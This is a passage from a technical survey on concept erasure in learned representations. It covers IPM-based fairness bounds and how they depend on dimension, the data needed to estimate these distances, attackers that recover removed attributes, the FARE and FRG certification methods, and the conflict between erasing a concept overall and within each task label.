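Kim and colleagues say that the exponent 1/3 may not be the best possible. Their proof caps each weight separately, so the total weight can grow with n. If the total stayed below a fixed M, the owner could let n grow without limit and obtain a bound of M · ε.

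The constant c in the bound cε^(1/3) matters as much as the exponent. The parity predictor satisfies the Fourier condition, since the amplitudes of its waves sum to 1 and the products of amplitude and frequency sum to about 79. Its gap is 1 when ε is 0.08. Since 0.08^(1/3) is about 0.43, c must be at least 2.3 for a class that contains this predictor. An owner who assumed c = 1 would report that the predictor's gap is at most 0.43, even though the predictor is always right.

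**Very smooth predictors.** The third row requires f to have derivatives of every order, with a limit on how fast they grow. The proof expands f as a Taylor series, which is a sum of products of coordinates such as z₁²z₂. It then rewrites each product as a combination of powers of weighted sums θ · z, whose averages the sigmoid IPM controls, and adds up the differences. The resulting bound is proportional to ε, which looks much better than ε^(1/3).

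However, the rewriting step makes the constant in the bound very large. For a product of r coordinates in m dimensions, the weights can add up to e^((m−1)r). The final constant has the square of a quantity containing e^(m−1) in its exponent. With m = 8 and all other factors equal to 1, it is about e^1,200,000. A sharper proof may well give a smaller constant, but this one supports only a statement about proportions, not a usable number.

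*Gaussian-kernel machines* belong to this class. They are predictors built from weighted sums of the Gaussian similarities introduced earlier, with a cap on their norm. The kernel's width affects the constant. A narrow kernel can separate points that a wide one treats as almost equal. In the two-point example, a Gaussian bump of width 0.005 centred on 0 has norm 1 and outputs 1 for women and about 0.02 for men.

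The second and third rows take φ to be a polynomial, φ(w) = wᵏ. The bound for k = 1 limits the difference in average scores, and adding the bound for k = 2 also limits the difference in the variance of scores. Kim and colleagues note that low-order polynomials can approximate reasonably smooth functions, but a threshold has a jump, and no polynomial stays close to it on both sides of the jump. Among thresholded predictors, only linear ones have a guarantee. The bounds therefore don't limit the difference in approval rates when a bank approves loans by thresholding a Gaussian-kernel score, or how well a vendor can guess gender by thresholding such a score.

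Kim and colleagues defend the restriction to smooth predictors by arguing that the encoder is already complicated, so a simple predictor on top should be enough and a complicated one would make the whole model needlessly complex. That is a reasonable expectation for an indifferent vendor, but an adversarial vendor has no reason to keep the model simple.

### The ReLU IPM and the number of dimensions

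Many predictors are Lipschitz but not smooth in this strong sense, including any network made of ReLU units. Park and colleagues address these predictors with discriminators of the form max(θ · z + μ, 0), where θ has length 1, μ lies between −1 and 1, and Z lies in the ball of radius 1. As with the sigmoid, the IPM is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. But the fixed length of θ makes every discriminator 1-Lipschitz, so this IPM is never larger than the Wasserstein distance, and for the two nearby points it is at most 0.01.

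The theorem concerns β-smooth predictors. For β = 1, these are functions with a fixed cap on their values and slopes. For β = 2, the first derivatives must satisfy such a cap on their slopes too, and larger values of β require more derivatives. If the ReLU IPM is ε and Z has d dimensions, the gap in average output is at most

- c · ε^(2β/(d+3)) if β is below (d + 3)/2,
- c · ε if β is above (d + 3)/2,

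where c depends on d and β.

The exponent comes from *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks and applications* (Yang and Zhou, 2023), which shows that ReLU units with total weight M can approximate any β-smooth function with an error of order M^(−2β/(d+3−2β)), if β is below (d + 3)/2. For β = 1, halving the error takes about 23 times as much weight when d = 8 and about 1.5 billion times as much when d = 60. Park and colleagues put this error into the approximation argument and choose M so that M · ε and the error are equally large. If β is above (d + 3)/2, a fixed total weight is enough for any accuracy, so the bound is proportional to ε.

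For β = 1 and with the constant c left aside, the limits are as follows.

| Dimensions d | Exponent 2/(d + 3) | Limit at IPM 0.01 | IPM needed for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 3 · 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 0.047 | 0.81 | 3 · 10⁻²² |
| 60 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 3 · 10⁻³² |
| 4,096 | 0.0005 | 0.998 | 3 · 10⁻²⁰⁵⁰ |

The first three dimensions in the table are the ones Kim and colleagues used for their three main datasets. Even with 40 dimensions, sampling error alone would be far larger than the IPM required in the last column, so no owner could measure an IPM that small.

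The Fourier theorem keeps the exponent at 1/3 in every dimension by covering fewer predictors. A cap on a function's slope does not cap its Fourier norm, so the dimension still affects which predictors meet the theorem's condition.

Replacing ReLU units with sigmoids does not help much either. Yang and Zhou's result also covers threshold units, and the same argument gives the exponent 2β/(d + 1). For Lipschitz predictors and an IPM of 0.01, the limit falls from 0.43 to 0.36 in 8 dimensions but stays at 0.998 in 4,096.

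A better proof could improve the ReLU exponent only slightly. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, study the *max-sliced Wasserstein distance*, which is the largest Wasserstein distance between the projections of two distributions onto any single line. A ReLU discriminator is a 1-Lipschitz function of one such projection, so the ReLU IPM cannot exceed this distance.

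Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that for every d ≥ 2 and every small enough ρ, two distributions in the unit ball can have a Wasserstein distance of at least ρ but a max-sliced distance of at most C · ρ^(1+d/2), where C depends only on d. Therefore, no bound on Lipschitz predictors in terms of the ReLU IPM can have an exponent above 2/(d + 2). Park and colleagues obtain an exponent of 2/(d + 3), which is almost the same when d is large.

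The construction uses many thin discs facing different directions. The two distributions differ only in how they spread probability across the thickness of each disc. Projecting onto a line shows that difference clearly only when the line is nearly perpendicular to the disc, and each line is nearly perpendicular to only a few discs. A function that follows the layers through the thickness of every disc can add up the small differences.

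These are worst cases, and simpler distributions allow better bounds. Suppose one distribution sits on N distinct points, and moving each part of the other's probability to the nearest of those points produces the first. Niles-Weed and Shkrob show that the Wasserstein distance between the two is then at most C√d · N times the max-sliced distance, where C is a universal constant. This bound would help an owner who trained against the max-sliced distance. It does not apply directly to the ReLU IPM, which can be smaller than the max-sliced distance.

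The proof of Park and colleagues' fairness theorem also needs a correction. The theorem is stated for any Lipschitz φ, and the proof assumes that applying φ increases the gap by at most a constant factor, which is false in general. In the earlier lender example, the gap in average scores is zero, but women all score 0.5 and men score 0.2 or 0.8. Applying φ(w) = |w − 0.5|, which is 1-Lipschitz, gives averages of 0 for women and 0.3 for men. The theorem holds if the smoothness condition applies to φ∘f instead of f. The table is unaffected, because a Lipschitz function of a Lipschitz function is still Lipschitz. But a very smooth f combined with the hinge, which has a kink, no longer qualifies for the better exponent.

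### Language-model activations

Several open language models with seven or eight billion parameters use 4,096-dimensional vectors to represent each token, a word or piece of a word, at every layer. If an owner erased a concept from such vectors and measured a ReLU IPM of 0.01, the theorem would limit the gap of a general Lipschitz predictor to 0.998 times an unknown constant. Every predictor with outputs between 0 and 1 already has a gap of at most 1, so the owner would learn almost nothing from this bound.

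Assuming that the predictor is smooth does not fix the bound, because a limit proportional to the IPM requires smoothness β above 2,049.5, which means bounding more than two thousand orders of derivatives. A ReLU network has kinks, so it already fails the condition on second derivatives. Yang and Zhou remark that d is large in practical applications, so it is reasonable to expect functions to fall below the critical smoothness.

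The limit also depends on the scale of the activations, because the theorem assumes vectors of length at most 1. If the activations have lengths up to R, the owner must divide them by R. A predictor that was 1-Lipschitz on the original vectors is then R-Lipschitz on the rescaled ones, and the limit grows by a factor of R.

Some guarantees hold in any dimension. The sigmoid IPM bounds the gap for every linear threshold, including a linear probe. The ReLU IPM bounds the gap at M · ε for every network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, because δ is zero in the approximation argument. Here M is the network's total weight, the sum over units of the output weight times the length of the input weight vector. For the network that computes the parity of 101 signs, with the strings rescaled to length 1, M is about 10,000, so the bound rules out that network's success only if the IPM is below 0.0001.

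A lower effective dimension would also help. If all the activations lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the owner can use k in place of d. With k = 8, the limit returns to 0.43 times a constant. The owner would need to know that the activations lie exactly in that subspace, or else account for any part outside it.

### Experiments with several kinds of predictor

The bounds are so loose in these dimensions that we need experiments to find out whether the small discriminator classes work in practice. Kim and colleagues tested the sigmoid IPM on three main datasets.

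| Dataset | People | Concept | Label | Dimensions of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | More than 40,000 from the 1994 US census | Gender | Income above $50,000 | 60 |
| COMPAS | More than 5,000 with criminal records in Florida | Race | Reoffending within two years | 8 |
| Health | More than 60,000 patients | Age above or below 70 | Index of the risk of death | 40 |

They first trained an encoder to reconstruct the records while keeping the sigmoid IPM small, without using the label. They then froze it and trained five kinds of predictor: a linear model, a Gaussian-kernel classifier, a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, and networks with one and two hidden layers of sigmoids. A leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They compared this approach with LAFTR, a method by Madras and colleagues which uses a larger network as its discriminator.

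On COMPAS, the sigmoid IPM gave a much smaller gap at the same accuracy for all five predictors. On the other two datasets, it was competitive or better. The main measure was the difference in the rate of positive predictions, which depends on a threshold. For four of the five predictors, the experiments therefore measured a gap that the theorems do not bound.

The Health dataset contains the patient records that Madras and colleagues used. The encoder was again trained without the labels for medical conditions. Kim and colleagues trained a Gaussian-kernel classifier for each of five conditions, compared the methods at similar accuracy, and averaged the results over five runs. Each table cell shows accuracy followed by the gap.

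| Label | No erasure | LAFTR | Sigmoid IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 66.5%, 0.110 | 64.2%, 0.103 | 64.6%, 0.055 |
| METAB3 | 66.9%, 0.093 | 66.2%, 0.091 | 66.4%, 0.084 |
| ARTHSPIN | 69.5%, 0.062 | 69.0%, 0.047 | 69.2%, 0.036 |
| NEUMENT | 75.9%, 0.302 | 73.0%, 0.170 | 72.8%, 0.138 |
| RESPR4 | 73.0%, 0.011 | 72.7%, 0.009 | 72.7%, 0.003 |

The sigmoid IPM gave the smallest gap for all five labels. It reduced the average gap from 0.116 to 0.063, while LAFTR reduced it to 0.084. The benefit varied widely between labels. For METAB3 the gap barely changed, and for NEUMENT it more than halved but remained larger than any other gap in that column.

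In another test on Adult, Kim and colleagues created tasks by drawing a random direction in the representation space of an encoder trained only to reconstruct the data, then labelling people by which side of a boundary they fell on, with some noise. Linear predictors of these labels again had smaller gaps with their method than with LAFTR at the same accuracy. Random tasks are good evidence about a typical indifferent vendor but little evidence about the worst case, since a random direction is unlikely to be the one that best separates the groups.

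The test closest to a language model setting used Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity. The encoder took vectors from BERT, an early language model, as input, and the predictor was a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids. The gap fell from 0.042 without erasure to 0.013, compared with 0.021 for LAFTR. Both methods lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 79.0%. On ACSIncome, a newer census dataset, the gap fell from 0.135 to 0.017, compared with 0.027 for LAFTR.

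The simpler discriminator also had practical advantages. LAFTR took 17% to 21% longer to train on the three main datasets. On Adult, its results changed considerably with the learning rate under one common optimiser, while those of the sigmoid IPM stayed stable. Part of the improvement may arise because a single sigmoid is easier to train well than a network, so the owner is less likely to stop at a poor discriminator.

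Park and colleagues tested the ReLU IPM on Adult, on a Dutch census dataset, and on Crime, a dataset of American communities. The concept was gender in the first two. In Crime, it was whether the Black share of a community's population was high or low. The predictors were a linear model, a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units. They compared the ReLU IPM with methods including LAFTR, the sigmoid IPM, a version of MMD, and an IPM with a neural network as discriminator.

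The results are curves of the gap against accuracy. The ReLU IPM was at least competitive on all three datasets and did best on Crime, though by small margins. The MMD method had difficulty reducing the gap below a certain level. This set-up trains the encoder and the predictor together on the same label, so it is a weaker test of unforeseen uses than the five Health labels.

Both papers measure how strongly predictors of income, crime or illness depend on gender, race or age, but neither trains a predictor for the concept itself. Their experiments therefore model the indifferent vendor, and the reported gaps are only a lower bound on what an adversarial vendor could achieve.

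For NEUMENT, a gap of 0.138 means the illness classifier's output already predicts a patient's age group with a balanced accuracy of about 57%. Without erasure, the same calculation gives 65%. A classifier trained to predict age from the erased representation might score near 57% or well above it. The sigmoid IPM would limit that classifier's accuracy only if the classifier were linear.

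## From a training loss to a certified number

The bounds so far assume population averages and the best discriminator in V, but a training run provides only sample averages and a partly trained discriminator. More data reduces the sampling error, but it does not close any gap between the trained discriminator and the best one in V.

### How much data an estimate needs

Much of the theory on sampling comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Some GANs train on an IPM, so results about estimating IPMs also apply to erasure.

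*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) starts with the Wasserstein distance between a Gaussian distribution and a sample drawn from it. The Gaussian has d dimensions and is scaled so that its vectors have length about 1. When d is large, two independent draws are almost always about 1.41 apart. In 4,096 dimensions, even the nearest of 10,000 earlier draws is about 1.36 from a new one. Turning the sample into the full distribution would mean moving nearly all the probability at least that far. The Wasserstein distance between them is therefore at least 1.1, unless the sample grows exponentially with d.

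Two separate samples from the same Gaussian are also at least 1.1 apart. An owner could therefore measure a distance above 1 between the representations of women and men even if the encoder had erased gender perfectly.

The estimate is much better when V contains only neural networks of one fixed design with p adjustable parameters. Arora and colleagues prove that a sample of order p/ε², times a logarithmic factor, is enough to estimate this distance to within ε. The proof has three steps:

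1. Choose a finite grid of parameter settings, fine enough that every network in V behaves almost like one on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to p.
2. For a single network, the chance that its sample average is far from its true average falls exponentially with the sample size.
3. Add up these chances over the grid. The total is small once the sample size exceeds a multiple of p/ε², so with high probability every network's average is accurate at the same time.

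A single sigmoid unit on a 60-dimensional representation has p = 61 parameters. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the sample size p/ε² is about 6,000 people. For a network with a million parameters it is 100 million, far more than any of the fairness datasets contain. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size, so a smaller sample may also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

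Park and colleagues prove a similar result for the ReLU IPM. With n people in each group, the estimate is within c/√n + ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ε²n/16), where c is a constant. Four times as much data halves the error, regardless of the number of dimensions. For the Wasserstein distance, they quote an error of order n^(−1/(d+1)) in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in 60 dimensions takes about 2 · 10¹⁸ times as much data.

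Even at the faster rate, ε shrinks slowly compared with what the bounds on predictors require. At 95% confidence and with 10,000 people per group, ε is about 0.077. The earlier bound for Lipschitz predictors in eight dimensions required a ReLU IPM of about 3 · 10⁻⁶ to limit the gap to 0.1. Confirming such a value with this inequality would take more than six trillion people per group.

All these rates assume that the two distributions were fixed before sampling. In erasure, however, the encoder was trained on the sample, and a large encoder may arrange the training records so that every discriminator in V fails on them while new records remain easy to separate. The owner therefore has to freeze the encoder and measure the distance on people whose records were not used in training.

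### What a small class misses

If a sample is large enough to give accurate averages for every network in V, no network in V can distinguish it from the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose that women's representations follow a continuous distribution, while the encoder maps every man to one of m fixed points drawn in advance from that distribution. A vendor with a list of the m points can identify everyone's gender. But Arora and colleagues show that if m is of order p/ε², with the same logarithmic factor, no network in V has a gap above ε.

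More data does not help here. The distance really is small for this V, and a larger sample only confirms it.

In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) explain that V should be large enough that a small IPM implies similar distributions, but small enough that a sample gives a good estimate of the IPM. The first requirement seems easy to meet if we consider only an IPM of exactly zero, because even single sigmoid or ReLU units then guarantee identical distributions, as described earlier.

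A small positive value is much less informative because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the ratio between a stronger distance and the distance measured by a small class of networks can be arbitrarily large.

The choice of functions in V matters as well as their number. In the earlier example of strings of 101 signs, linear thresholds almost entirely miss the parity. Suppose V instead contains the product of each subset of the signs. This class has 2¹⁰¹ members, but about 15,000 strings from each group are enough to estimate every gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions. An owner who suspected a parity could therefore test for it with a modest amount of data. But this class would miss other patterns, and the owner has to choose V without knowing which pattern the encoder has left behind.

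### A trained discriminator gives a lower bound

No discriminator in V can have a gap above the IPM, so a trained discriminator's gap is only a lower bound on the IPM, apart from sampling error. A gap of 0.3 shows that erasure failed, but a gap of 0.01 doesn't show that it succeeded, because the discriminator may be poor. To promise that no vendor will exceed some gap, the owner needs an upper bound on the IPM.

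Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave the best-known demonstration of how large the difference can be. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, to encode Twitter messages and predict either whether a message had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it mentioned another user. The concept to erase was the writer's race, gender or age group. The race labels were predicted from the writer's location and choice of words. Both groups were the same size, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

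During training, the discriminator's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, to predict the concept. The attacker had the same design as the discriminator and used the same training and test messages.

| Task | Concept | New attacker, no erasure | New attacker, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
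| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the discriminator's accuracy after erasure was 49.0%. Reversing its guesses gives 51.0%, so an owner who relied on the discriminator would report a gap of 0.02. The attacker's accuracy of 56.0% means the gap was at least 0.12. On another 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%, a gap of about 0.19.

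The encoder might have overfitted, hiding race in the training messages but not in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the encoder's training messages and testing them on the other 10%. The attackers' accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so race was still recoverable from messages the discriminator had trained on. This suggests that the problem was a failure to find a strong enough discriminator during training, rather than overfitting to the sample. The encoder keeps changing during training and can encode race in ways the current discriminator detects poorly, whereas a new attacker trains on fixed representations.

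Stronger discriminators helped, but not consistently. In the emoji task, using five discriminators at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the task. For age, a discriminator with 5,000 hidden units left the attacker at 60.2%, slightly better than with no erasure. No setting in which the encoder could still learn its task reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance.

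Those networks are tiny by current standards, but the pattern has reappeared in newer work. *PASS* (2025) tested several adversarial methods for hiding people's gender and identity in data about their physical activities. For every method, the classifier trained alongside the erasure recovered little, and a new one recovered significantly more. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered attributes with a separate classifier after adversarial training. Recovery was less accurate than from a model trained without the adversarial term, so the erasure had partly worked, as it had for Elazar and Goldberg.

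*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove gender from the vectors that face-recognition systems store. In one variant of the method, the discriminator's balanced accuracy was at most 51.8% at each of four erasure strengths, while a newly trained network reached at least 62.2%. Part of that difference may arise because the discriminator in this variant received a noisy version of each vector, while the new network received the clean one.

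A new attacker can also fail, as when a deep network trained on some of these vectors without rescaling them put every face in the larger group. Öztürk and colleagues therefore trained four kinds of attacker (a neural network, a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour method and a kernel classifier) and reported the best result. Their final method kept the best attacker's balanced accuracy for gender at or below 52.5%, while the recognition system still accepted 82.4% of genuine matches. Adding more attackers, including some trained on the test datasets, changed such near-chance results by at most 3.5%.

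This is much stronger evidence than a discriminator's training score, but it is still a lower bound. Öztürk and colleagues prove that any attacker's performance also gives a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much the vector reduces uncertainty about gender. They conclude that an attacker doing no better than chance is not evidence of removal.

### Ways to obtain an upper bound

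One solution is to use a metric such as MMD, which needs no search because a formula gives the largest gap over the whole class. Only the sampling error remains, and for a bounded kernel it shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. However, the bound covers only functions in that kernel's space. In the patient records, a neural network recovered age group even though the MMD was tiny.

Another solution is to choose an encoder whose output distribution the owner can calculate. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2022) uses invertible networks, so the owner can convert the probability density of the original records into the density of the representations. With both groups' densities, the owner can work out the best discriminator at every point and bound the total variation distance. But nobody knows the density of the original records, and Jovanović and colleagues object that estimating it with high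 confidence generally requires restrictive assumptions, for example about how smoothly it varies.

They propose that a practical certificate should hold with high probability for the owner's actual, finite sample, require no assumptions about the data or the vendor's model, and give a number below 1 on real datasets. They argue that no earlier method met all of these requirements. The sigmoid IPM, for instance, covers a limited set of predictors and assumes that gradient descent finds the best sigmoid.

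### A certificate from a finite number of cells

FARE, the method that Jovanović and colleagues introduced, meets these requirements by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts people into k cells using questions about their records, and everyone in a cell gets the same vector. A vendor can then do no more than assign an output to each cell. The best discriminator guesses, in each cell, the group that is more common there after correcting for the overall sizes of the groups. Its balanced accuracy is

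Σ over cells i of pᵢ · max( qᵢ(0) / 2q(0), qᵢ(1) / 2q(1) ),

where pᵢ is the share of all people who are in cell i, qᵢ(s) is the share of that cell's people who belong to group s, and q(s) is group s's share of the population. No search is necessary, so only the sampling error remains. FARE limits it in three steps, which together fail with probability at most 5%.

The earlier three-value example shows how the steps work. Women have Z = 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and men with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the owner has three separate samples of 10,000 people, each half women, and every cell contains exactly the expected number of people.

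1. **Group sizes.** The first sample shows that each group's share of the population is at least 0.486, so 1/2q(s) is at most 1.029. This step may fail with probability 0.005.
2. **Cells.** In the second sample, 2,500 of the 3,500 people with Z = 0 are women, or 71.4%. The true share is at most 73.3%. Multiplying by 1.029 gives a limit of 0.754 for this cell. The limit is 0.538 for Z = 1 and 0.754 for Z = 2. The probability that any of these limits fails is at most 0.04.
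3. **Average.** In the third sample, 35%, 30% and 35% of people are in the three cells, so the average limit is 0.6895. Adding 0.0035 for sampling error gives 0.693, again with a failure probability of 0.005.

So no classifier can predict gender with balanced accuracy above 69.3%, and no vendor's prediction gap can exceed 2 · 0.693 − 1, or about 0.39. The true maximum gap is 0.30. With a million people in each sample, the certified bound on the gap would fall to about 0.31.

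The owner can use the encoder's training data for the first step, because the group sizes do not depend on the encoder. The other two steps need data from people whose records did not influence the tree.

Jovanović and colleagues applied the procedure to the Health dataset, this time dividing patients at age 60. With one FARE encoder, a small neural network predicted the patients' risk index with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.262, below the certificate of 0.391. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half to predict the risk index and half to predict the age group. Some had larger gaps than the first network, including some trained only for accuracy, but all were below 0.391. These tests could have exposed a mistake in the certificate, but only the proof covers classifiers that nobody has tried.

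### The price of the certificate

Restricting the encoder to a few cells discards information about the person. The table gives results for California census records, where the label is whether income exceeds $50,000 and the concept is sex. Always guessing the more common income class would be right 64% of the time. The first column shows the priority used to choose the tree's questions.

| Priority | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap |
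|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balance of both | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balance of both | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

When accuracy was the priority, going from 3 to 50 cells raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and more than doubled the certified gap. Part of the increase in the gap may reflect a real risk, because smaller cells can separate the sexes better. The rest is statistical, because each cell contains fewer people and the limits must hold for more cells at once. The measured gap fell over the same range, which shows that the gap for one income classifier is a poor guide to the worst case.

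On the main tasks, the most accurate FARE encoders came within 1.5 percentage points of models trained on the original records. Accuracy fell more for labels that the tree had not used in training. With the measured gap held to at most 0.20, accuracy on NEUMENT, one of the five medical conditions from the earlier experiments, was 73.2% for FARE and 76.6% for the sigmoid IPM. The certificate for that FARE encoder was 0.72, which is too high to be reassuring. For ARTHSPIN, a stricter FARE encoder had a certificate of 0.12 and allowed 69.5% accuracy. It brought the measured gap down to 0.05, which none of the sigmoid IPM encoders tested did for that condition.

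The method also depends on finding useful cells. When Jovanović and colleagues replaced the tree with ordinary clustering, which ignores the concept, the certificates were still valid but much worse. Their datasets are tables of census and insurance records, where a few dozen questions can summarise most of what a predictor needs.

### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE calculates a certificate after training, so an owner who needs a gap below 0.1 has to try different settings until one produces it. FRG, a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues, lets the owner choose the largest acceptable gap ε and the failure probability δ before training. It also allows an ordinary neural encoder instead of one limited to a fixed number of cells.

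FRG divides the data in two. It uses one part to train an encoder and then a separate adversary, which predicts the concept from the frozen representations. It runs the adversary on the other part and calculates a confidence interval for the adversary's prediction gap. FRG returns the encoder if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. It does not test a second encoder on the same data, because an encoder that passes after many attempts may have passed by luck.

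Luo and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of three datasets with δ = 0.1. FRG kept the gap below ε in at least 90% of runs, even when the task was to predict the concept itself, and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Most of the six other methods exceeded ε in more than 10% of runs on at least one dataset, even after tuning on validation data. FARE also kept the gap below ε, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its predictors were usually less accurate than FRG's, especially when ε was small.

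FRG's tighter number depends on an assumption that FARE doesn't need. The proof requires the best possible adversary, but in practice Luo and colleagues use a network trained by gradient descent. The confidence interval covers the sampling error in that network's gap, but not the difference between its gap and the largest possible one. They considered theoretical upper bounds instead but found them too loose to be practical.

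For ordinary tabular data, a well-trained adversary may come close to the best one, and the experiments are consistent with that. This assumption can fail when the concept is encoded as the parity of 101 signs, because gradient descent would almost certainly not find the parity. The adversary would then stay near chance, and the encoder would pass the test even though the concept is fully recoverable.

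## When the concept is correlated with the task, or the population changes

Even if the IPM over the whole population is zero, a vendor who knows one more fact about each person may still recover the concept. That fact is often the label of the task for which the owner released the data. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the task label Y is whether the patient has a collapsed lung, and the concept S is whether they have a chest tube. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together.

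### Equal groups overall, unequal groups within each label

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a tube and 100 without, and its encoder's output Z is either 0 or 1. The table shows how many patients in each category have Z = 1.

| | With a tube | Without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 40 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Healthy lung | 0 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| All patients | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

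Z is 1 for 40% of patients in each group, so every IPM between the groups is zero. Z is still useful for diagnosis, because it is 1 for 60% of patients with a collapsed lung and 20% of the others. But among patients with a collapsed lung, Z is 1 for half of those with a tube and all of those without. A vendor who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung and sees Z = 0 can be certain the patient had a tube.

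He and colleagues give a more extreme example, which works like the earlier coin-flipping encoder with the task label as the coin. Z is 1 when Y and S differ and 0 when they match. A predictor that outputs Z gives false alarms for everyone with Y = 0 in one group and nobody in the other. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, also warn that a perfectly fair representation can still allow the largest possible gaps in error rates.

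The difference does appear in the IPMs computed within each label, which bound the equalized-odds gap. In the hospital example, the total variation distance is 0.5 among patients with a collapsed lung and 0.25 among the others.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of inferring the concept. *Imputation* uses only the concept's association with the task label, so it works without the representation. *Conditional leakage* is whatever the representation reveals about the concept among people with the same label.

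They measure both with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a tube gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

Let β be the share of tube patients who have a collapsed lung minus the same share among the other patients. Someone who uses the diagnosis as a guess at tube status, reversing it if β is negative, reaches an AUROC of

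½ + |β|/2.

In the hospital example, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the diagnosis alone gives 0.8. He and colleagues used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest, so β is about 0.77 and the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

Without conditional leakage, no attacker who uses the representation can exceed this value. Exceeding it therefore shows that there is conditional leakage, but an attacker who stays below it may have missed the leakage. In the hospital example, an attacker who uses Z alone scores 0.5, below the ceiling of 0.8, even though an attacker who also knows the diagnosis can infer the tube with certainty for some patients.

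### Why the two kinds of erasure conflict

If β is not zero, removing the concept both overall and within each label also removes the task signal. To see why, suppose there is no conditional leakage, and let f be any function of Z. Whether or not patients have a tube, the average of f is then g₁ among those with a collapsed lung and g₀ among the others.

1. Let π₁ be the share of tube patients with a collapsed lung. The average of f among tube patients is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀).
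2. Let π₀ be the same share among patients without a tube. Their average is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀).
3. The difference between the two groups is (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀) = β(g₁ − g₀).
4. Overall erasure requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average of f no longer differs between the diagnoses.

He and colleagues prove this for linear functions, where each kind of erasure only has to equalise averages. Linear guardedness therefore cannot hold both overall and within each label while a linear task signal remains. They prove a similar result for complete independence and arbitrary functions.

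Taking the largest difference over V in step 3 shows that, without conditional leakage, the IPM between the concept's groups equals |β| times the IPM between the two diagnoses. If a representation of the New Zealand X-rays separated the diagnoses with a total variation distance of 0.8, the distance between the tube groups would be about 0.62. An owner who trains until the distance between the tube groups is 0.1 must have lost most of the task signal or left conditional leakage.

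*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows the loss of signal in an experiment with three useful factors, only one of which depended on the concept. That factor became harder to recover as its dependence grew. The other two remained almost perfectly recoverable, and recovery of the concept stayed at chance throughout.

For a linear score, overall erasure has to offset the higher rate of collapsed lungs among patients with tubes, usually by lowering their scores relative to other patients'. Suppose that within each tube group, a sick patient outranks a healthy one 90% of the time, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width. With β = 0.6, He and colleagues' formula predicts that a sick patient with a tube will outrank a healthy patient without one only 70% of the time. It predicts 98% for a sick patient without a tube and a healthy patient with one, but such pairs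 are rare. With the patient numbers in the hospital example, the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.77.

Removing conditional leakage about one named concept does not protect other attributes. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers every attribute at once. It assumes that every label is possible for every input, as when labels contain some noise. If a representation then raises the best accuracy on the task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, it also raises the best chance of guessing some attribute correctly by about that factor or more, even for someone who already knows the label. That attribute may be artificial and of no interest to anyone. The result can fail without the assumption. If the input fully determines the label, a representation can consist of the label alone, which reveals nothing more to someone who already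 knows it.

### Tests on chest X-rays and faces

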